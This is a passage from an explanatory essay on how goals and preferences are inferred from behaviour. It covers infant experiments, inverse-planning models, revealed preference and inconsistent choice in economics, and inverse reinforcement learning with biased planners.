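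Armstrong also makes an argument about an agent whose inner workings are fully known. Its entire program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its preference. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch lets it do so. Or it might want to press whichever button the switch last selected. There is nothing more to learn about the agent, so there is plausibly no correct answer.

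The implications for people are less clear. The agent with the buttons does so little that one could reasonably deny that it wants anything. A person forced to change her behaviour would complain, plan to undo the change, or be relieved when it ended. An intentional realist can accept all of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems and still hold that she has definite preferences, because the theorems concern only what follows from her policy. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), distinguishes between Davidson's project of working out a mind from behaviour and Lewis's project of working it out from all the physical facts. The theorems are about behavioural evidence, as in Davidson's project, and Armstrong and Mindermann use two imaginary poker programs to suggest that an agent's internal algorithm may reveal more.

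Armstrong doesn't think it matters much in practice if preferences exist only from a human point of view, because people can still use empathy and reflection to work out roughly what they want. But a machine wouldn't adopt that point of view by default. Its designers would have to give it the human way of separating goals from mistakes, even if it could already predict everything people do.

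## How do people infer one another's goals?

People, like machines, observe behaviour that many different goals could explain, yet they mostly agree about what others want. Most people who see a man patting his pockets in front of a locked door will say that he is looking for his keys. People must therefore share some assumptions about how goals lead to actions. Psychologists have tried to identify these assumptions by testing infants, who have had little time to learn any, and by comparing adults' judgements with mathematical models.

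### A ball jumps over a barrier

Infants can't say what they expect, so experimenters measure how long they look at a scene. A baby who sees the same scene repeatedly gets bored, but usually looks longer when something surprising happens. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with simple animations.

*Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal* (Premack and Premack, 1997) gives a simplified account of the experiment. One group of 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. Another group saw the same jump with no barrier. Both groups then saw two scenes without a barrier. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, and in the other it jumped as before. The infants who had seen the barrier looked longer at the jump, although they had already watched that movement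 many times. The others looked equally long at both scenes.

Gergely and his colleagues concluded that the first group understood the jump as the shortest available way to a goal, and so expected the circle to take the shortest way again. The second group had seen it jump for no reason and expected nothing in particular. The article's abstract applies Dennett's requirement to babies, calling the ability to evaluate an agent's rationality "a necessary requirement for applying the intentional stance".

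The Premacks accept the result but not this explanation. They think infants attribute a goal to anything that moves by itself and keeps heading for a target, and expect it to have the "motor competence" to adjust when the target or an obstacle moves. They also object that if a thing had to be rational to have intentions, there could be no irrational agents. But that doesn't follow from a claim about what infants recognise. If infants attributed goals only to things that moved efficiently, they would overlook some irrational agents, but those agents would still have goals.

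The two explanations are otherwise fairly close, because going straight ahead once the barrier has gone is the kind of adjustment the Premacks mean. They differ mainly over whether infants think about minds, a point on which Gergely's group later partly conceded. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports that 9-month-olds can interpret such animations too, but argues that they do so without attributing beliefs or desires. They understand that an action is a way to reach an outcome, and only later learn to attribute a desire for that outcome.

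Later experiments have supported the basic finding. *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events* describes an experiment by Csibra and colleagues in which infants saw a ball jump while passing behind a screen and seemed to infer a hidden barrier. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, found that 4-month-olds' pupils widened when someone fed another person in an irrational way, but only when the scene gave them plenty of context. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that 6-month-olds expected an agent to take the most efficient path even if it had previously moved inefficiently. Infants seem to expect efficiency from the start and to keep expecting it after a lapse, which fits badly with the idea that they check whether something is rational before giving it a goal.

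### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

In a 2002 study by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király, 14-month-olds watched an adult bend down and light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69 percent of the infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, but only 21 percent did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers thought the infants had reasoned that she must have had some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when she was holding the blanket.

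Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket simply distracted the infants. They repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. In a new version, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket five minutes earlier and played ball with the infant without using her hands, so the infant was used to the blanket by the time she lit the lamp. Her hands were still occupied, but 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch.

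The distraction account predicted the result and the rational account did not, although a defender of the rational account could say that the infants had just watched her play without her hands and took the head touch for more of the same game. Beisert and colleagues also tried to distract infants from an adult whose hands were free by putting red smiley faces on the table. Eight of 15 infants copied her, a rate that didn't differ significantly from the rate in either original condition.

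Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed instead that infants copy a movement more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. An infant who bends down to a lamp has to lean on the table with both hands, as the free-handed adult did. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the evidence for this proposal has other explanations, and that the proposal can't account for the infants who copied the adult after getting used to the blanket. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children after a delay. Almost half of them imitated the head touch, but the researchers found no evidence of rational inference. The head-touch experiment is therefore much weaker evidence that infants expect agents to be rational than the experiments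 with barriers are.

### Goals that nobody achieved

An observer who assumed that people always get what they want could never tell that someone had failed. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether toddlers make this assumption. He gave 40 children aged 18 months five unfamiliar objects, one at a time. One was a toy dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. One group first watched an adult try three times to pull it apart, but his hand slipped off the end each time. The adult failed similarly with the other objects, for example by dropping a string of beads just outside a cylinder.

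These children performed an average of 4.0 of the five intended acts, although they had never seen any of them completed. Children who had watched the adult succeed averaged 3.8, those who had seen no demonstration averaged 1.2, and those who had watched the adult handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular averaged 1.0. Nine of the ten children in this last group copied at least one of the adult's movements, so toddlers do sometimes copy exactly what they see. But when the adult seemed to be trying and failing, they did what he seemed to want.

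In a second experiment, 30 children watched a person's fingers slip off the dumbbell, and 30 watched mechanical pincers make the same movements. Sixty percent of the first group then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of the second. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects. However, no group saw the pincers succeed, so the children may just have been less willing to imitate a machine.

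Under the greedy planner-reward pair, people want exactly what they do, so the adult wanted his hand to slip. Toddlers evidently prefer to explain what he did as an imperfect attempt at a simple goal. But they were wrong about this adult, who, as Meltzoff notes, intended only to look as if he was trying.

### Inverse planning

Mathematical models can test more exactly how observers balance goals against mistakes. According to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, people have a rough model of how an agent plans to reach a goal, and run it backwards to get from the actions to the goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after seeing some actions is given by

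*P*(goal | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | goal) × *P*(goal).

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The other term on the right comes from the assumed planner, which is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of the best route to the goal starting with that action. β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β rises it gets closer to always taking the best route.

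Suppose that an agent can walk around a wall or go through a gap in it, and that it wants to reach either A or B. An observer thinks both goals are equally likely. Getting to A costs 10 by going around and 11 through the gap. Getting to B costs 12 by going around and 10 through the gap. The agent goes around. If β is 1:

- *P*(around | A) = e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.73
- *P*(around | B) = e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹² + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.12
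- *P*(A | around) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) ≈ 0.86

If β is only 0.2, the same detour raises the probability of A from 50 percent to 58 percent, because an erratic agent might well have taken the long way to B. If β were −1, the agent would tend to choose the worse route, and the probability of A would fall to 23 percent. The observer therefore can't infer the agent's goal from its route without some idea of how competent the agent is. In these models β is never negative, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

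Baker and colleagues showed adults animations of dots moving through mazes and told them that these were intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each of three marked goals was whenever the dot paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had had in mind earlier. In the third, 23 people watched several journeys to one goal and predicted the alien's path from a new starting point. The researchers compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning, and with a simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The correlations were:

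| | Current goal | Earlier goal | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| May have a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model in the first two experiments, because most paths clearly indicated one goal. The two differed in cases like the wall with the gap. When the alien had gone around the wall and its latest steps could have led to either A or B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while under the simple rule the two were about equally likely. People evidently remembered that an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

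The third experiment addresses a problem similar to the one the greedy pair raises. Baker and colleagues point out that any path can be explained perfectly by supposing the agent wanted to visit every point along it. Their model avoids this by giving more complicated goals a lower prior probability. If a man makes one small detour on his walk home from work, it is probably chance. If he passes the same shop every day, even when he starts from somewhere else, he probably means to go there. People also weighed fit against simplicity, and became more confident of a subgoal as they saw more large detours through one place.

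But no single model was best throughout, and the researchers fitted β separately to each experiment. People may make different assumptions in different situations. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability* (2018) reports that the standard model, full inverse planning, became less accurate as tasks grew more complex, while a version that allowed for a bias about how predictable plans are did not.

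### Which choices reveal a preference?

People also infer lasting tastes from single choices. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet or, for half the students, could tolerate a particular electric shock. For example, someone who picks a single sweet X over a bag of four others probably loves X, whereas someone who picks a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with just one sweet may not care about X at all.

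A Boltzmann-rational model that added up the value of the items in each bag predicted the average rankings with a correlation of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. For sweets, it beat a formula that weighed up to ten features of each choice, such as the number of items in the bag. For shocks, a formula with only two features beat the model, and a single feature fitted about half the students' individual rankings better than the model did. People seem to reason less uniformly about what others will put up with than about what they enjoy.

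Jern and colleagues also tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If someone always picks the best option, we learn nothing new about her tastes when she makes the same choice again. But 30 people judged that repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference. So observers do not assume perfect choice, even when nobody has told them about mistakes. It is less clear which kind of imperfect planner they assume, because changing the model's rule for choosing made little difference to its predictions about sweets. Psychologists who infer observers' assumptions from their judgements therefore also face underdetermination.

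### Observers who expect mistakes

In all these models, people's mistakes are random. Real mistakes usually have causes that an observer can recognise, such as not looking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models an agent that plans a few steps, acts and then plans again. An observer using this model can infer the agent's goal even if the agent walks into a dead end on the way.

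False beliefs are another common cause. If a woman walks to a café that has closed down, an observer who assumes she knows this must look for some other errand. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a model that infers goals and beliefs together. The agent forms a belief from what it has seen, then chooses actions, with some randomness, by estimating their cost in the world as it believes it to be. The observer assigns a probability to each combination of goal and belief. The model can therefore explain the walk as a sensible attempt to get coffee by someone who didn't know the café had closed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman add impatience and other systematic biases to the assumed planner.

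These models assume more rationality than they appear to, because they treat an odd action as reasonable given a short planning horizon or a false belief. They also allow more explanations of the same action, so the observer needs prior expectations about which beliefs and limitations are common, as well as which goals are.

### Using one's own mind as the model

People may be able to predict one another by simulation, without a theory of how others plan. On this account, which Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed, an observer imagines having the other person's beliefs and desires, decides what she would do, and predicts that he will do the same. She would follow something like the principle of humanity without having to know any rules of rationality. Because she makes the usual human mistakes herself, she should also predict them in others.

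Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued that people often fail to predict one another's irrational choices. Their best-known example is Ellen Langer's 1975 experiment with one-dollar lottery tickets. Some people chose their own ticket and others were given one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others for $1.96. People who only hear about the experiment do not expect this gap. Nichols and Stich reasoned that people should expect it if they use their own decision-making to predict the sellers. People who rely on a theory that treats others as fairly rational would make this mistake.

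Defenders of simulation reply that reading about a ticket is not like owning one, so the observers simulated the choice from the wrong input. In 1995, Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and colleagues also had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, which makes it a poor test case. The reply about inputs is plausible, but defenders could use it to excuse almost any failed prediction unless someone specifies in advance which inputs are good enough.

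Other mistakes look more like the result of simulation. In experiments by Leaf Van Boven and colleagues (2000), people who owned a mug overestimated what buyers would pay for it, and buyers underestimated what owners would demand. Both groups seem to have started from what the mug was worth to them. Jern and colleagues cite a study in which people's own opinions of political candidates influenced their guesses about other people's opinions, even when those people had voted differently.

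Simulation has more difficulty explaining how infants infer goals. Some psychologists think babies understand other people's reaching by drawing on their own experience of reaching. But *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) points out that babies also understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier. It adds that the appeal to experience doesn't explain how infants come to understand their own goals.

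A mixed account fits this evidence best. Nichols and Stich ended up with one in which people use their own reasoning to predict what others will infer, but rely on general information to predict many of their choices. Both methods supply assumptions about what people want. Simulation uses the observer's own tastes as a guide, which is why observers don't seriously consider that the man at the locked door might be patting his pockets for enjoyment.

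### Must attributors assume rationality because they do?

These experiments show that people usually expect others to pursue goals fairly efficiently, but not that this expectation is necessary for attributing goals. Similarly, people tend to interpret bumps and hollows in a shaded picture by assuming that light comes from above, but a surface lit from below still has a shape. Fodor and Lepore could accept every result here and say that babies expect efficiency because agents are in fact mostly efficient. Davidson's argument about what gives a belief its content would be unaffected if babies did not expect efficiency.

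The findings matter more for Dennett's account because his ideal interpreter uses everyday methods perfectly. Those methods allow for failure, since toddlers recognise failed attempts and adults don't expect perfect choices. They also depend on expectations about which goals are likely, and these expectations don't follow from the assumption that people are rational.

A model can fit people's judgements about goals well even if those judgements are wrong. Baker's aliens were dots on a screen and Jern's choosers were imaginary, so people's judgements could not be checked against real goals. A machine that inferred goals exactly as people do would make the same mistakes they do.

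## Does an inconsistent chooser have true preferences to recover?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a woman takes an apple when she could have had a pear, they conclude that she prefers the apple. They use these preferences to judge whether a tax or a new product makes her better off. The method works only if her choices are consistent, even though it seems to need no assumptions about her psychology.

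The usual consistency condition is that if a person picks *a* from a menu, she must still pick *a* when some of the other options are removed. Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that a person's choices satisfy this condition if and only if there is a single ranking on which she always picks the highest option available.

*Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) illustrates a failure with a diner whom Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa invented in 1957. He orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but switches to steak when it also offers frogs' legs, which he dislikes. Luce and Raiffa explained that he takes the frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen, and he wants steak only from a good kitchen. On that account his preferences are stable and the options were not really the same each time, as with Davidson's renter. His choices alone could not have shown this.

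Even perfectly consistent choices may not reveal a person's preferences without further assumptions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, imagine someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1. If an experimenter only offers him pairs that don't include 0 or 1, then however many she tries, she can find a smooth-looking preference that fits all his answers but ranks 0 above 1. She can rule it out by assuming that he prefers more to less, but that is already an assumption about what he wants.

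### Reversals and anchors

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found an inconsistency that is harder to explain away than the diner's. They used pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. David Grether and Charles Plott later used this pair:

- safe bet: win $4 with probability 35/36, lose $1 with probability 1/36 (average $3.86)
- long shot: win $16 with probability 11/36, lose $1.50 with probability 25/36 (average $3.85)

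Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. Her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, which is worth $5 to her, and she prefers $5 to $3.50, which is what the safe bet is worth to her.

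Grether and Plott (1979) set out to show that this finding had no relevance to economics. They suspected, among other things, that people with nothing at stake hadn't bothered to think. But reversals became more common when money depended on the answers. When participants chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56 percent of the time if they got a flat fee and 70 percent of the time if their answers affected their pay.

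The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) attributed most reversals to excessive prices for long shots, and only about a tenth to real cycles of preference. But calling those prices excessive assumes that people's choices reveal their true preferences.

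Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy it. Those with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) later tried the same manipulation and found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, so the effect of a random number is probably smaller than it was in the original study.

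Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give a similar example from a coffee mug experiment. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who chose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational because everyone could leave with either a mug or money, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

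### Keeping only the comparisons that never change

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge which options are better for a person without deciding whether that person has true preferences. They separate the options from circumstances that a planner would consider irrelevant, such as a default, an anchor or the order of a list. They then count *x* as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the circumstances.

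Suppose that a student values the keyboard at $16 after seeing a low number and at $56 after seeing a high one, and that she can have either the keyboard or a sum of money:

| Sum offered | After a low number | After a high number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | keyboard | keyboard | keyboard is better |
| $20 | money | keyboard | none |
| $35 | money | keyboard | none |
| $50 | money | keyboard | none |
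| $60 | money | money | money is better |

If a shop sells her the keyboard for $35, the rule doesn't settle whether she gained or lost. It gives the planner no verdicts at all when presentation alone determines what someone chooses, as with a man who always takes whichever dish is at the front of the counter. With ten dishes, it would leave all 45 pairs unranked.

The comparisons that survive can never form a cycle, even if the person's choices from pairs do. Suppose that *a* were better than *b*, *b* better than *c*, and *c* better than *a* in Bernheim and Rangel's sense. She has to choose something from a menu of all three, but each option is one she is supposed never to choose when one of the others is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can yield more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

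To judge more cases, a planner must therefore ignore some choices. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and more of them picked something unhealthy when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than after lunch. A planner could ignore the late-afternoon choices because hunger distorts judgement, or the after-lunch choices because people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't resolve this kind of dispute. They treat choice itself as the standard of welfare, so they don't claim to be recovering a hidden preference.

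### Assuming a theory of mistakes

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, do want to recover the hidden preference, and their example shows how knowing about a mistake can help. A woman bets on a coin as follows:

1. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She takes one that pays only $85 on heads and $120 on tails, so she must think that tails is more likely. After three tails she bets the other way, and if she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. She evidently believes that a run of one result makes the other "due", which is the gambler's fallacy.
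2. After three heads, she is offered a gamble with fruit as the prize. She prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails.
3. If she thought the coin was fair, this would be baffling, because the gamble she rejects gives the same chance of each fruit and more of it. But she expects tails, so she thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples. She must like oranges more.

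An economist who assumed the chooser was rational would have missed this. The method works well here because a coin has a real probability of landing heads and we can safely assume she wants more money.

Kőszegi and Rabin admit that the same behaviour could involve no mistake, since she could simply enjoy betting on tails after three heads. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts what she will do in new cases. They also argue that choices wouldn't settle what is good for people even if everyone were rational. Imagine someone who would be happiest if a painful early death were unavoidable, less happy eating cake when she could have died, and least happy dying when she could have had cake. She would always choose the cake, like everybody else. Nobody believes that such people exist, but only because of common sense about what people want. Economists had thus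 reached a conclusion much like Armstrong and Mindermann's through a different argument.

A theory of mistakes is harder to find for the mug. Infante and colleagues contrast it with household energy, where customers often pay more than they need to for the same product. That is clearly a mistake, because we can rank the contracts by price, whatever anyone thinks of them. We have no similar way to rank owning a mug against having $5.

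### When the true preference can be found

Even a complete theory of someone's mistakes may not be enough to recover their true preferences. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) studies a planner who knows exactly how the presentation of options affects a person's choices and wants to discover her true ranking, or at least the best way to present the options to her. In both of the paper's main examples, her true ranking of four products is *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*.

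In one example, a chooser takes the first product she sees that is good enough, and only her top two, *a* and *c*, are good enough. She picks whichever of them comes first, so a planner will never learn which she prefers, however often he changes the order.

In the other, she shops online and the results fill two pages, with two products on each. She takes the best product in stock on the first page, and looks at the second only if everything on the first is out of stock. When the first page shows *a* and *b*, her choices reveal that she prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, which leaves 6 of the 24 possible rankings. When it shows *a* and *d*, they reveal that she prefers *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. Only 4 rankings fit both sets of choices, and all have *a* and *c* in the top two places. The planner should therefore put *a* and *c* on the first page, even though he still doesn't know which she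 likes best.

Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will identify a best presentation if and only if enough data would identify the true ranking. They also describe people about whom the planner can learn nothing useful. Write *d*(*R*, *f*) for the ranking that someone with true ranking *R* seems to have under presentation *f*. The hopeless cases are those in which, for any two presentations *f* and *g*,

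*d*(*d*(*R*, *f*), *g*) = *d*(*R*, *g*).

This means that someone who *truly* had the ranking she displays under *f* would behave just as she does under every other presentation. So each presentation would be perfect for some person whom the planner can't distinguish from her, and he can't rule out any presentation. The shopper who settles for a good enough product and someone who always accepts the default are both examples.

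The planner in these examples is also unusually well informed. To know whether a real shopper stops at the first acceptable product or never opens the second page, a planner would need evidence other than her choices, such as a record of her eye movements.

### One set of totals, two populations

Economists often know even less, because they see only how many people chose each option. Caliari and Petri show what can go wrong by giving Luce and Raiffa's diner some company. In the table, all four diners would choose either chicken or steak over frogs' legs:

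| Diner | Chicken or steak | Chicken, steak or frogs' legs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Prefers steak | steak | steak |
| Switches to steak | chicken | steak |
| Switches to chicken | steak | chicken |

Suppose that half the people in one town prefer chicken and half prefer steak. In another town, half the people switch from chicken to steak when frogs' legs are on the menu, and the other half switch from steak to chicken. Restaurants in both towns sell equal amounts of chicken and steak, whether or not they offer frogs' legs. Running out of steak would disappoint half the customers in the first town. In the second, it is unclear whom the shortage would hurt, because everyone's choice depends on a dish that nobody orders.

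A small change in the totals would break this match. If 51 percent chose chicken from both menus, at least 2 percent of the town would have to be consistent. But a match is easier to get when tastes vary more. Caliari and Petri prove that if no single ranking belongs to more than a quarter of a consistent population, a population with no consistent members could produce the same totals. An economist could tell the towns apart by recording each person's choice from both menus. She would then know who was inconsistent, but not what the inconsistent people really wanted.

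### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues argue that many economists simply assume that an inconsistent chooser has true preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose steering people towards the decisions they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues think this approach, known as preference purification, treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the errors, which come from the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside forms coherent preferences.

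They test the idea on a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine giving him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, and otherwise leaving him as he was. Would the display still affect him? They argue that it might:

1. The improved Joe knows how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake.
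2. These facts may not settle which is better for him, all things considered.
3. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front.
4. So the ordinary Joe's inconsistency may not be an error of reasoning either.

A critic could reject step 2 by arguing that a rational person must rank every pair of options. But the improved Joe might then have to rank some options arbitrarily. If he happened to rank fruit first, it would be odd to conclude that the ordinary Joe had preferred fruit all along.

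Leonard Savage's theorem requires complete and consistent preferences, but he once found that his own violated its axioms. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. If 100 lottery tickets decide the results, the two options in each pair differ on only 11 tickets, and in the same way both times. Savage considered those 11 tickets alone, found that he would rather have the $500,000, and reversed his second preference. He thought he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe that this was the only correct way to resolve the inconsistency, since he might have reflected differently and changed the first preference.

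Defenders of purification have several replies. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, answered them in the journal that published their critique. They acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. He treats preferences as overall judgements, and his account never required sound reasoning to rank every pair of options.

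*The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent, so no rational agent trapped inside her has to produce them. But there may still be many ways to make her attitudes coherent, as there were for Savage.

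People's own judgments of their choices are better evidence. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to fit them. These people hold themselves to a standard of consistency, much as Davidson claimed, and regard at least some of their violations as mistakes. But a revised choice may reflect a new preference, so it doesn't prove that the person had that preference before.

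### No preference, or one that nobody can find?

Like Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is in front, the shopper who settles for a good enough product takes whichever of *a* and *c* comes first. Benkert and Netzer stipulate that she prefers *c*, so she has a preference that her choices underdetermine. Joe's preference may instead be indeterminate, meaning that he has no preference between cake and fruit at all. No record of their choices under different displays could reveal this difference.

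Whether inconsistent choosers have true preferences matters to anyone who wants to help them. A friend who puts *a* first in the shopper's list leaves her with something worse than she could have had. If Joe really has no preference, a cafeteria manager can't get his preference wrong, but she also can't justify putting the fruit in front by saying he truly wants it. She would need another reason, such as his health.

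Other evidence could distinguish them. If the shopper had plenty of time to compare *a* and *c* side by side, she would presumably choose *c* whichever came first. If Joe thought about cake and fruit just as carefully and his answer still depended on the display, we would have reason to doubt that he had a hidden preference. An intentional realist can accept this, because preferences can be real states even if people don't have one for every pair of options.

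An inconsistent person can also have definite preferences about some things and none about others. The student prefers the keyboard to $10, and $60 to the keyboard, whatever number she has seen. But she may have no exact price in between, in which case an economist who averaged her two answers and reported $36 as her true valuation would be inventing one.

Infante and colleagues allow that professionals sometimes have to reconcile a person's inconsistent answers. For example, a doctor may need to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk conflict. She can adjust the answers until they fit expected utility theory and act on the result, as long as she doesn't suppose she has discovered what the patient really preferred.

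## What happens when goals are inferred with a fixed model of the agent's mistakes?

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually hope to discover what a person wants by assuming a planner, which is a model of how the person turns goals into actions, and solving for the reward function. But they can't tell from behaviour which planner is right, and no planner simple enough to write down describes a real person exactly. So they need to know how inaccurate a planner can be before they infer the wrong goals.

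### Treating mistakes as noise

The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which

*P*(action) ∝ exp(β × value).

The value of an action includes whatever it leads to later, and a higher β again means fewer mistakes. When there are only two options, an observer can work backwards from how often the person chooses each:

*V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*) = ln(*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)) / β.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Suppose he smokes on nine of every ten occasions when he could. He is nine times as likely to smoke as to abstain, so the observer infers that he prefers smoking by ln 9 / β. This preference is about 2.2 units if β is 1 and 0.22 if β is 10, but it favors smoking for every positive β, because a Boltzmann-rational person who wanted to abstain would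 smoke on fewer than half of the occasions.

The formula can describe someone who sometimes makes mistakes, but not someone who nearly always makes the same one. Watching the smoker for longer only makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. He won't notice the error, because his predictions are good. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a good fit doesn't show that the inferred rewards are the person's own.

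### Writing the bias into the planner

An observer who knows how people tend to go wrong can build the error into the planner. The best-studied case is impatience. On the theory of hyperbolic discounting, a person values something that will arrive after a delay at

value / (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* measures how impatient she is. Suppose that *k* is 1, and that she can have a treat worth 10 now or a benefit worth 18 one step later:

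- now: the treat is worth 10 and the benefit 18/2 = 9, so she takes the treat
- with both three steps further off: the treat is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the benefit 18/5 = 3.6, so she prefers the benefit

She plans to wait for the benefit and then changes her mind when the treat is within reach. This can't happen with exponential discounting, which multiplies an option's value by the same factor for each step of delay. Moving both options three steps further away shrinks their values in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces these reversals.

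Suppose the treat is a cigarette and the benefit is whatever the smoker gains by abstaining. If β is 2.2, the gap between 10 and 9 makes him smoke nine times in ten. This behaviour fits a man who, leaving delay aside, values abstaining almost twice as much as smoking, but it also fits one who values the cigarette at 1.5 and abstaining at 1, since the gap is again 1 (1.5 − 1/2). An observer could distinguish them by offering the choice three steps earlier, when the first man would choose to smoke only about 8 percent of the time and the second about 60 percent. A man who threw away his cigarettes at night and bought more in the morning would seem merely erratic to an observer who assumed only noise.

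Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman introduced this way of inferring goals. They also distinguished two kinds of impatient planner. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, while a *sophisticated* agent does and plans around it. In their example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, which passes a donut store, and goes in at the last moment. Beth, who is sophisticated, gets to the café by a longer route that avoids the donuts.

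A perfectly rational person with either goal wouldn't take Alice's route, because the other donut store was closer to where she started. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses Bayes' rule to work out how well many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and planning style each explain a path. It infers that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donuts, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist them.

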